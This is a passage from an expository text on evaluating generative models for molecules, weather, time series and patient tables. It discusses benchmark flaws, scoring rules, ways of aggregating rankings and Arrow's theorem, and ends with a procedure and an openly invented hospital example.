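The tree search scored almost perfectly on the three simple measures, but its molecules did not resemble the training data. The random choice had the best FCD score because it returned real molecules. Novelty was the only measure that showed it wasn't generating new ones.

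Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) then showed in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* that a trivial generator could do well on all of these measures. Their program, AddCarbon, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in a molecule from the training data and returns the result if it is valid and absent from that data. AddCarbon had near-perfect validity, uniqueness and novelty, and among GuacaMol's trained baselines only the LSTM had a better FCD score. The novelty measure failed to detect such small changes to training molecules because it only checks for exact copies, a weakness it shares with tests for copied rows in tables.

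The other benchmark, MOSES, by Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues (2020), has a second test set of molecules whose *scaffolds*, or core ring structures, do not occur in the training data. This set tests whether a generator can go beyond familiar structures. MOSES also includes a simple baseline that joins fragments of training molecules at random. The baseline's molecules were all valid and about 99% were novel, but its FCD, for which lower is better, was 4.2, compared with 0.07 for a neural network that writes molecules as strings. The FCD therefore detected a weakness that the validity and novelty scores missed.

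Chemists adopted both benchmarks despite these faults. Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues (2022), for example, used both to test DiGress, a diffusion model that generates molecules as graphs. DiGress scored 0.68 on GuacaMol's version of the FCD, well below the older LSTM. Drug developers need molecules to do more than resemble known ones, and the rest takes laboratory work that a benchmark cannot automate.

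### Weather

Weather services usually run a forecast many times with small changes. This produces an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures that works like a sample from a generator. Each future contains temperature, pressure, wind and other variables at thousands of places. These variables move together. For example, a storm that arrives late in one town will probably be late in the next, and a general average of errors does not measure this relationship.

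Weather forecasters have an advantage over most users of generative models because they can soon compare their forecasts with the actual weather. But each forecast has only one outcome, so they need a rule that scores a whole distribution against a single result. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of 10 degrees tomorrow and a 40% chance of 20 degrees. If an ensemble were scored by its average distance from the outcome, with lower scores being better, one that matched these probabilities would have an expected score of 4.8. An ensemble with every member at 10 would have an expected score of only 4, so the rule would reward false certainty. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) fixes this by subtracting half the average distance between two members of the ensemble. This lowers the first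 ensemble's expected score to 2.4 and leaves the second's at 4.

The *energy score*, which Gneiting and Raftery (2007) describe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, extends the CRPS to several variables:

ES = average ‖X − y‖ − ½ × average ‖X − X′‖,

where y is the outcome, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. In theory, only the true distribution gets the best expected score. In practice, however, the energy score reacts weakly to wrong correlations, as Pinson and Tastu (2013) showed in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*.

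The energy score responds only weakly to errors in correlation, as the earlier example with two variables shows. In that example, generator A lost the correlation and generator B shifted the means. The expected energy score is 0.843 for a perfect forecast, 0.868 for A and 0.947 for B, so losing the entire correlation worsens the score by only 3%, while the shift worsens it by 12%. The best possible classifier rated the two faults as much closer in severity.

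Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) proposed the *variogram score* in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*. It checks whether the forecast gets the differences between variables right. For two variables, one version is

VS = [(y₁ − y₂)² − average (X₁ − X₂)²]².

The expected variogram score is 0.32 for a perfect forecast, 2.88 for A and 0.73 for B, so it ranks B well ahead of A. But if a forecast makes every temperature 5 degrees too high, the differences between temperatures stay the same, and so does the score. Forecasters therefore need both scores, or at least a separate check of the means.

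Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) standardised the comparison of global forecasts in *WeatherBench 2*. They fixed:

- the reference data, mainly ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model;
- the test year, 2020;
- the grid on which they compare forecasts, with less weight for the smaller grid cells near the poles;
- the main variables and scores, including the CRPS for ensembles;
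- the baselines, which include the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF.

They also published the evaluation code and a website of results, so developers can compare new models with a forecast that weather services use.

WeatherBench 2 settled less about how to compare joint distributions, because its main scores evaluate each place and variable separately. Shuffling an ensemble's values between members, independently at each place, would make every weather map unrealistic but leave the CRPS unchanged. The column-by-column generator of patients passed its tests for the same reason.

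Developers of weather models have added tests of whether a model gets the relations between places right. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared the diffusion model GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on 1,320 combinations of variable, height and forecast time, and GenCast did better on 97.2% of them. The paper also scored averages over whole regions, which come out wrong if a model gets those relations wrong.

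In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained a model using only the CRPS at single places, and it still learned realistic relations between them. The score alone couldn't have ensured this, but the model's design helped. One short list of random numbers influences the entire map, so places can't vary independently.

### Time series

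Time series such as heart traces, share prices and electricity use are usually cut into windows of equal length. The order of the readings matters, but many distances ignore it. In Euclidean distance, the pulse 0, 0, 1, 0 is 1.41 away from the same pulse one step earlier, 0, 1, 0, 0, but only 1 away from a flat line of zeros. A missing heartbeat is therefore closer to the original than one that comes slightly early. Dynamic time warping, which allows for stretching in time, gives the two pulses a distance of 0.

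In *TSGBench*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built what they call the first benchmark for generating time series. They compared ten methods on ten public datasets using twelve measures, including dynamic time warping, differences in *autocorrelation* (how strongly a series relates to its own past), a classifier test, a forecasting test and training time. They prepared all the data the same way but didn't tune the methods, both to save computing time and to treat every method alike. The methods' ranking varied with both the dataset and the measure.

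Ang and colleagues also criticised the common practice of cutting series into windows of 24 readings, which are often too short to show a full cycle. Three years later, *GenTS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still used 24 readings in its main test of newly generated series. One of its datasets is a heart trace with about 700 readings per second, so 24 readings cover about 0.03 seconds. This is far less than one heartbeat, so the test can't show whether a model generates a realistic heartbeat.

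GenTS is a software library with more than 25 models and datasets from six fields. Diffusion models did best overall at generating new time series, but the leading model depended on the measure. COSCI-GAN did especially well on two distance measures, and the diffusion model ImagenTime on the classifier and forecasting tests. Results for filling gaps were much clearer. The diffusion model CSDI was among the top three by squared error on 12 of 13 datasets. Gap-filling is easier to score because the hidden readings are known.

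The results on Physionet, a medical dataset, show how little a single score may mean. A simple flow-based model had the best forecasting score of six models but the worst Fréchet distance, 11.37 compared with 3.31 for the best. The classifier separated all six models' series from real ones almost perfectly, so each model's "discriminative score" was close to 0.5. This score measures how far the classifier's accuracy is from guessing, so 0.5 is the worst possible result. A reader used to AUCs, for which 0.5 is the best result, could easily misread these scores as good.

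*ConTSG-Bench* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that generate a time series to meet a request, such as "signal drops in the middle, then recovers". It scores realism separately from how well a series follows its description, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. None of the ten models tested was best on all eight datasets, and realism scores did not reliably predict how useful the series were for training classifiers. The models were also bad at detail. When the researchers gave them separate descriptions for four parts of a real network signal, the generated parts could be matched to the right descriptions only about as often as by chance.

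VerbalTS had the best overall results. Two of the benchmark's four authors had helped create VerbalTS, and the embedding used for many of the scores came from the earlier paper that introduced it. This doesn't invalidate the result, but an independent team should check it with another embedding.

None of the three has become a shared measure for time series. GenTS and ConTSG-Bench, both from 2026, discuss TSGBench and use some of the same kinds of measure, but each has its own datasets and protocol. Both are too new to judge by how widely they are used. One practical obstacle, according to Wang and colleagues, is that TSGBench's public code contains a template for models but not the ten methods it compared. The online leaderboard of ConTSG-Bench already covers ten datasets instead of eight and lets users choose how to weight 15 measures, so this one benchmark can produce several rankings.

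### Why some fields got further

Particle physicists and weather forecasters have come closest to a fair comparison, and both have a good source of reference data. Physicists can generate more with the Geant4 simulator whenever they need it. For the two larger datasets, the CaloChallenge organisers generated nine extra sets of 100,000 showers to see how much the scores of Geant4 showers vary by chance. A hospital couldn't collect that many extra patient records on demand. Forecasters can't rerun the weather, but they get new outcomes to test against every day.

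As Diefenbacher and colleagues note, errors in a simulation carry over to a generator trained on it. A generator with a perfect score on the CaloChallenge would match Geant4, but might not exactly match nature.

Both fields also have users who broadly agree on what they need. Physicists at particle colliders want accurate showers quickly, and weather services want good forecasts of the same few variables. This makes it easier to agree on which faults matter. People who generate time series have no such shared set of users, since a bank and a cardiologist would worry about different errors.

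Checking a generated record against known laws can prove that it is wrong, but not that a set of records has the right distribution. Chemists, for example, can check the rules of bonding exactly, but molecules that satisfy them all can still be useless. The physical features in the CaloChallenge are more informative because physicists compare their whole distributions with those of real showers.

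Four cases are too few to show which of these advantages matters most, especially since particle physics and weather forecasting each have several. But the cases suggest that "time series" may be too broad a category for one benchmark. Cardiologists could agree on features of a heart trace, such as the interval between beats and the height of each wave, more easily than all users of time series could on a general distance. They could then compare the joint distribution of those features in real and generated traces, as physicists do with showers.

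## How can models be ranked when no measure is agreed?

Most fields lack the advantages of particle physics and weather forecasting. A hospital choosing among several generators of patient tables has imperfect measures that may disagree. It can still find out which measures detect the faults that matter to it, then decide how to combine their scores.

### Testing the measures first

The simplest test of a measure is to damage real data in a known way and check that the score gets worse. Räisä and colleagues built such tests from artificial data. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, used photographs of faces and bedrooms. They compared 2,000 real images with a second set, in which they

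- replaced a growing share of real images with the output of an early GAN;
- replaced whole clusters of similar images with the cluster's centre, to imitate mode collapse;
- removed whole clusters and filled the gap with images from other clusters;
- shifted images by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees;
- added copies of training images.

A good measure should ignore small shifts and rotations but respond to fake, collapsed and missing images. To test whether a measure detects copying, Xu and colleagues added copies of training images to the generated sample and checked whether the gap between its distance to held-out images and its distance to training images grew.

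The Inception Score did badly. On bedroom images it improved as fake images replaced real ones, and it hardly changed even when almost all clusters were missing. It also failed to detect copying. MMD, FID and a nearest-neighbour classifier did well on features from a neural network. On raw pixels, however, every distance treated slightly shifted photographs as a different distribution. The Wasserstein distance on pixels to the real set was even lower for images with collapsed clusters than for a second set of real images.

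The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label, real or generated, of the image closest to it. With typical GANs, most real and generated images had a generated image as their nearest neighbour. The classifier was therefore often wrong about real images and usually right about generated ones, which suggests that the GANs' output clustered around a few centres. Reporting the two accuracies separately helps because overall accuracy would hide this pattern.

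Passing such a test only shows that a measure detects faults of the size tested. Xu and colleagues removed whole clusters, but Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that even their best tests rarely detected the loss of half a cluster. As Alaa and colleagues made the digits 1 to 9 steadily rarer in a set of handwritten digits, β-recall fell, but ordinary precision and recall did not change until those digits had disappeared. A hospital should therefore test its measures with the smallest loss that would matter to it, such as half the patients with a rare disease.

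### Testing against a known distribution

Testing whether a score ranks trained generators correctly requires knowing the true distribution. Tests on damaged data show only whether the score responds to a fault. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) therefore used the distribution of one generator, Image-GPT, as the true one. Image-GPT can compute the exact probability of any image it produces. They drew 100,000 small images from it and trained six other models on 70,000 of them. These models also provide likelihoods, or close bounds on them, so the team could estimate each model's KL divergence from the Image-GPT distribution. They saved the models every five epochs and ranked the versions from epochs 15 to 45, leaving out earlier ones to focus on close comparisons.

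The table shows how well the usual image measures reproduced the ranking by KL divergence. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Measure | Kendall's τ with KL divergence | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| FID corrected for sample size | 0.81 | 90% |
| FID with standardised resizing | 0.79 | 90% |
| KID | 0.78 | 89% |
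| FID | 0.70 | 85% |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 79% |

FID put about one in seven pairs of models in the wrong order. These errors matter most among good models, where FID could vary a lot while the KL divergence hardly changed. Betzalel and colleagues recommend dropping the Inception Score, using the corrected FID and reporting several measures.

KL divergence is a debatable standard, since a generator that mostly produces noise can have a good likelihood. But the team also computed the reverse divergence, which penalises a generator for producing images that are improbable in reality, and the two rankings agreed closely (τ = 0.89). A bigger limitation is that the method excludes GANs and other generators without a usable likelihood. Image-GPT's pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the scores. Their Inception features were much closer to a normal distribution, which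 FID assumes, than those of ImageNet photographs.

The same idea works for tables. Jiang and colleagues drew rows from published causal models to find out which measures reflect the structure of the data, and a hospital could do the same with a causal model of its own patients.

### Rescaling and averaging

The hospital now has a few measures it trusts and still needs a decision. Livieris and colleagues describe two common ways to get one. Researchers count how many measures each generator wins, or they rescale the scores and average them. A usual way to rescale is

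rescaled score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score).

This makes the result depend on which other generators are in the comparison. Suppose generator A scores 0.90 on utility and 0.70 on fidelity, and generator B scores 0.80 and 0.75. A third generator, C, is the worst on both. If C scores 0.70 on utility and 0.25 on fidelity, A's average is 0.95 and B's is 0.75, so A wins. If C scores 0.10 and 0.65 instead, A's average is 0.75 and B's is 0.94, so B wins. The winner changes because a very low score from C on one measure shrinks the difference between A and B on that measure, even though nobody would use C.

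Researchers can scale each measure between fixed reference points, such as the scores of a simple baseline and a second sample of real data, instead of between the worst and best generators' scores. A scaled score of 0.8 then means that a generator is 80% of the way from the baseline to real data, regardless of how the other generators score. This works only if the two reference points are far apart, because otherwise small errors in either one change the result a lot.

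### Weighted totals

A weighted total gives each measure a fixed share of the final score. Ketata, Schambach and Günnemann (2026), in *CDMD*, use one to compare their new diffusion model with nine other generators on seven tables. They put all measures on a scale from 0 to 100 and average them into fidelity (F), utility (U) and privacy (P). They then report

Q = (F + U)/2 and S = (F + U + P)/3.

F combines a score for single columns, a score for pairs of columns, α-precision and β-recall. U is the performance of a predictor trained on the generated rows. P combines authenticity with a test of whether generated rows lie closer to the training rows than to held-out ones. The table shows some of the averages.

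| Source of the rows | F | U | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training table | 86.5 | 86.2 | 0.3 | 86.4 | 57.7 |
| CDMD | 84.9 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 85.1 | 81.8 |
| TabSyn | 83.6 | 85.0 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 81.6 |
| SMOTE | 82.9 | 84.3 | 19.2 | 83.6 | 62.2 |
| CTGAN | 67.5 | 79.5 | 83.6 | 73.5 | 76.9 |
| CTSyn | 63.5 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 67.8 | 74.0 |

The ranking depends heavily on which total is used. SMOTE ranks fourth of the ten generators on Q and last on S. A copy of the training table ranks above every generator on Q but below all of them on S.

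Equal weights also don't give the three qualities equal influence. The ten generators' privacy scores span 67 points and their utility scores only 13, so privacy affects the order on S far more. CDMD leads TabSyn on S by only 0.2 points. If privacy counted for half the total and the other two qualities for a quarter each, TabSyn would lead by 0.1.

Unrealistic data can also get a high privacy score. On a table about online news, TabDDPM failed almost completely, with a fidelity of 18.8, but had a perfect privacy score of 100 because its rows were too unrealistic to resemble any record in the training data. As described earlier, authenticity counts about half of new real records as copies when a table has many columns, so even a perfect generator would have a privacy score of only roughly 75. CTSyn's score of 86.4 therefore probably reflects unrealistic rows rather than extra protection.

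Reference scores also help in judging fidelity. The real training rows score only about 50 on β-recall when compared with the test rows, so CDMD's score of 44 is close to what real data achieve, even though it looks poor on a scale of 100.

Averaging over datasets can mislead in the same way as averaging over measures. TabDDPM beat CTGAN on five of the seven tables, but its average Q is lower (72.5 against 73.5) because it failed on the other two. Someone who needs a generator that never fails badly might accept this ranking, but someone with a table like the five where TabDDPM won would choose the worse model by following it.

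No single way of weighting a benchmark's scores is right for everyone. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) treats a benchmark as a list of separate scores. Users apply their own weights to these scores, and each set of weights produces its own ranking. This requires researchers to publish the separate scores as well as the total.

### Average ranks

Ranks avoid the problem of units. Each measure orders the generators, and the generator with the lowest average rank comes first. Suppose five measures rank three generators as follows.

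| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the measures | A | B | C |
| The other two | B | C | A |

The average ranks are

- A: (3 × 1 + 2 × 3)/5 = 1.8
- B: (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/5 = 1.6
- C: (3 × 3 + 2 × 2)/5 = 2.6

so B wins. C is worse than B on all five measures, so one might drop it from the comparison. A then comes first on three measures and second on two, for an average of 1.4, while B stays at 1.6. A now wins, although no score of A or B has changed. C had affected the result because two measures placed it between B and A, which pushed A down to third place. A developer could exploit this by entering a weak variant of a model alongside the main one.

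The *Friedman test* estimates how often ranks this uneven would arise if every measure ordered the generators at random. For k generators, n measures and average ranks Rᵢ, it uses

12n / [k(k + 1)] × sum of [Rᵢ − (k + 1)/2]².

In the example this is 5 × (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36) = 2.8. Random orders would give a value at least this high about 37% of the time, so five measures are not enough to show that the three generators differ.

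Livieris and colleagues use a variant called *aligned ranks*. They subtract the average score for each measure from every score on that measure, then rank all the differences together. They applied this method to five generators of travel ratings, using four measures. A Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as a blend of several normal distributions, ranked first.

This result is weaker than it looks because the units of one measure give it more influence than any other. The ordinary Friedman test does not require measures on comparable scales, but the version Livieris and colleagues used does, although they write otherwise. Their column-by-column measure ranged from 11 to 42, while all other scores lay between 0 and 0.8, so its five differences take the top two and bottom three of the 20 places.

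The overall test also found no significant difference between the generators (p = 0.22). Statisticians usually compare pairs only if the overall test finds a difference. Livieris and colleagues compared pairs anyway and reported that the mixture model was significantly better than each of the others. On a second dataset, about obesity, the overall test again found no significant difference (p = 0.34), but they again reported significant differences between some pairs.

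The Friedman test is easier to justify with one measure and many datasets than with many measures. Datasets can serve as a rough sample of the tables people might use a generator on, but measures are not a sample of anything in particular, and several may test nearly the same quality.

### Why no ranking rule is perfect

The reversal between A and B is an example of a general problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' rankings of candidates, and it applies equally to measures that rank generators. Suppose there are at least three generators and two measures, and we want a rule that turns any combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

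- if every measure ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too;
- the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the measures order X and Y;
- no single measure always decides the result.

Average ranks violate the condition that only the measures' order of X and Y should matter, since C affected the order of A and B. Majority voting between pairs meets all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found an example in older results for language models on a logic test:

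| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so there is no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. In 44 of the subjects, they also found cases in which adding one model reversed the order of two others by average rank. In one case, adding a less accurate model moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

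These searches targeted problem cases, so they don't show how often an ordinary comparison goes wrong. Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which majority voting always works. One is that the generators can be arranged in a line, for instance from fast and rough to slow and accurate, so that each measure ranks one generator highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

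It also holds for the ranking A, B, C in the example. Majority voting produces that ranking, and removing C leaves A ahead of B. But A is last on two of the five measures. If those two test for copying and the other three are similar measures of fidelity, A has a majority only because the researcher included more measures of fidelity. A hospital that wants to publish its table should not accept that ranking.

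Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied the same problem with tasks in place of measures. They tested 18 benchmarks of language and image models: 11 benchmarks that combine ranks and 7 that average scores. For those 11, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then added the weaker ones and checked whether the order at the top had changed.

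Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, because they also use the size of the differences between models. Zhang and Hardt found that rankings based on these averages can be unstable too. If you replace half of a task's labels with random ones, the gaps between models' scores on that task shrink by about half. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the task now counts for less in the average, so the overall ranking can change.

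In both groups, benchmarks whose tasks ranked the models more differently were also more sensitive to such changes. A stable ranking may therefore mean only that all the tasks measure much the same thing. For the same reason, agreement between measures is a poor basis for choosing them to compare generators. A researcher who keeps only fidelity measures will get a more stable ranking, but it won't reflect privacy.

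### Leaving some models unranked

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to give up a complete ranking. Generator X *Pareto-dominates* generator Y if X is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Whether X dominates Y does not depend on any other generator, on the units of the measures or on how they are weighted.

*CDMD* compares ten generators. Five can be ruled out on average fidelity, utility and privacy because another generator dominates them, meaning it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. For example, TabSyn dominates SMOTE, and CTGAN dominates TabDDPM. This method doesn't rank the remaining five, which are CDMD, TabSyn, TVAE, CTGAN and CTSyn.

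Removing dominated generators is a useful first step, but a generator can remain because of one misleading score. CTSyn has by far the lowest utility of the ten and remains only because it has the highest privacy score, which may result from unrealistic rows. A tiny difference can also keep a generator in, so researchers should treat scores as equal when they differ by no more than the variation between runs. GUIDE, the protocol by Simionescu and Costa, allows for this variation when it checks for dominance.

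Dominance also becomes rarer with more measures. If m measures ranked the generators independently and at random, the chance that one given generator would dominate another would be 1/2ᵐ, which is 1 in 8 for three measures but about 1 in 1,000 for ten. Someone who reports ten measures may be unable to rule out any generator, which is another reason to use only a few measures.

### One method for every field

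Tadesse, Ogallo and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Agnostic and Multi-Level Evaluation of Generative Models*, propose a method called MPEGO that is meant to work for any kind of data. Users choose the features that matter to them, such as the weight of a molecule or the age of a patient, and divide each feature into ranges. If a range contains a share g of the generated records and a share r of the real ones, MPEGO computes Yule's Y, a measure of association from 1912:

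Y = [√(g(1 − r)) − √(r(1 − g))] / [√(g(1 − r)) + √(r(1 − g))].

The score for the range is 1 − |Y|, which is 1 if the two shares are equal. Averaging over ranges gives a score for the feature, and averaging over features gives a global score. The averages can be weighted.

Suppose 10% of real patients are over 70 but 20% of generated ones are. Then Y is 0.2 and the score is 0.80. A molecule generator that produces heavy molecules 20% of the time instead of 10% also scores 0.80 for that weight range. In both cases the odds of a record falling in the range are 2.25 times too high, so the score has the same statistical meaning in both fields, but it doesn't show whether the errors are equally serious. Too many elderly patients could ruin a hospital's planning, while a chemist might simply discard the extra heavy molecules.

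The global score is much harder to compare because it depends on the chosen features, and adding features that are easy to match can raise it. Tadesse and colleagues compared molecules from two generators, GCPN and GraphAF, with two sets of training molecules. They used six features, and aromaticity scored a perfect 1.000 every time. They also tested two generators of ions for making semiconductors on seven features, four of which scored 1.000 for both generators. One generator, MolGX, had a global score of 0.858 but averaged only 0.67 on the other three features.

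Even within chemistry, the ranking changed with the dataset. GCPN scored higher than GraphAF on ZINC-250K, a collection of small molecules (0.882 to 0.821), but lower on MOSES (0.584 to 0.714). Tadesse and colleagues tested the method only on molecules and ions and left other fields to future work.

MPEGO also treats each feature separately, so it misses relations between variables unless a user defines a feature that captures them. In the earlier table of six real and six generated patients, the generated patients would score 1.00 on age, pressure and diagnosis. A user could add the feature "pressure above 140 and hypertension", which describes three real patients but only one generated patient. The score on that feature would be 0.62.

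Researchers in different fields can therefore use the same calculation, MPEGO, to describe their generators' errors in the same terms, but they cannot use it to rank quality across fields. For example, scores of 0.88 for a chemistry generator and 0.85 for a medical one would not show that the chemistry generator is better.

### A procedure for comparing generators

The following steps don't require a shared measure, and they let readers with different priorities use the same results.

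1. State what the records are for, and set any hard limits. A limit such as "an attack on membership must not exceed an AUC of 0.60" avoids having to decide how much privacy is worth one point of fidelity.

2. Choose a few measures for that use, with all their settings, and test them by damaging real data. Drop those that miss the faults you care about. If several measures respond to the same faults, keep one, so that no quality gets extra votes. Publish the choice before seeing any generator's results, because otherwise it is easy to prefer the measures on which your own model wins.

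3. Score three reference tables along with the generators. A fresh sample of real records gives the real-against-real score. A simple baseline, such as drawing each column separately, shows how much a measure rewards trivial success. A copy of the training table shows which measures reward copying. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) points out that both FID and the Inception Score give a very good score to a model that merely memorises a small sample.

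4. Give every generator the same tuning effort, including your own, and report what it was. Ketata and colleagues ran the rival generators with their default settings, on the grounds that earlier papers had used the same established datasets. It is therefore unclear whether tuning would have closed TabSyn's gap of 0.2 points.

5. Repeat the training with different random seeds and, if possible, different splits of the data. Count a difference only if it clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

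6. Publish the code and the generated records, so that others can apply measures that you didn't choose or that don't exist yet. If the records could expose patients, repeat the comparison on a public dataset and publish those records instead.

7. Report the scores on every measure, including those that disagree with your conclusion. Say which generators no other generator dominates. If you also give a single ranking, show how it changes when you drop one measure or one generator, or change the weights. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package, does this kind of check for benchmarks with many tasks.

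### An invented example

Suppose a hospital wants to publish a generated table so that outside researchers can train classifiers to predict readmission. It decides that a membership attack must not exceed an AUC of 0.60. It then tests four measures on real records. It drops a column-by-column score because the score doesn't change when the hospital shuffles the diagnoses between patients. It keeps the AUC of a classifier trained on the generated rows, the AUC of boosted trees that try to tell generated rows from held-out real ones, and the AUC of the membership attack.

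All scores in the table are invented. The four generators' scores are averages over five runs, and they typically vary between runs by 0.01 for utility and membership and 0.02 for detection.

| Source of the rows | Utility (higher is better) | Detection (0.5 is best) | Membership (0.5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh real sample | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy of the training table | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
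| Column-by-column baseline | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Generator 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Generator 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Generator 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Generator 4 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The reference rows show that utility and detection scores can't reveal copying, and that a good membership score alone doesn't show that a generator is good, since the baseline has one too. On utility, generator 1 achieves 91% of the real rows' improvement over the baseline, generator 2 86%, generator 3 83% and generator 4 69%.

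Generator 1 has the best utility but exceeds the limit on membership, so the hospital can't publish its rows. Generator 4 is worse than generator 2 on all three measures. The choice is therefore between generators 2 and 3.

Generator 2 has the best average rank among the four, at 1.7 against 2.0 for generator 3. But its leads on utility and detection are no larger than the variation between runs, while generator 3's lead on membership is three times that variation. The hospital should report that it found no clear difference between the two in usefulness or realism, and that generator 3 leaks less information. Since it plans to publish the table, it has good reason to choose generator 3.

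Another hospital could reach a different decision from the same table. If it planned to keep the rows on its own secure computers and use them only to train a classifier, it could drop the limit on membership and choose generator 1.
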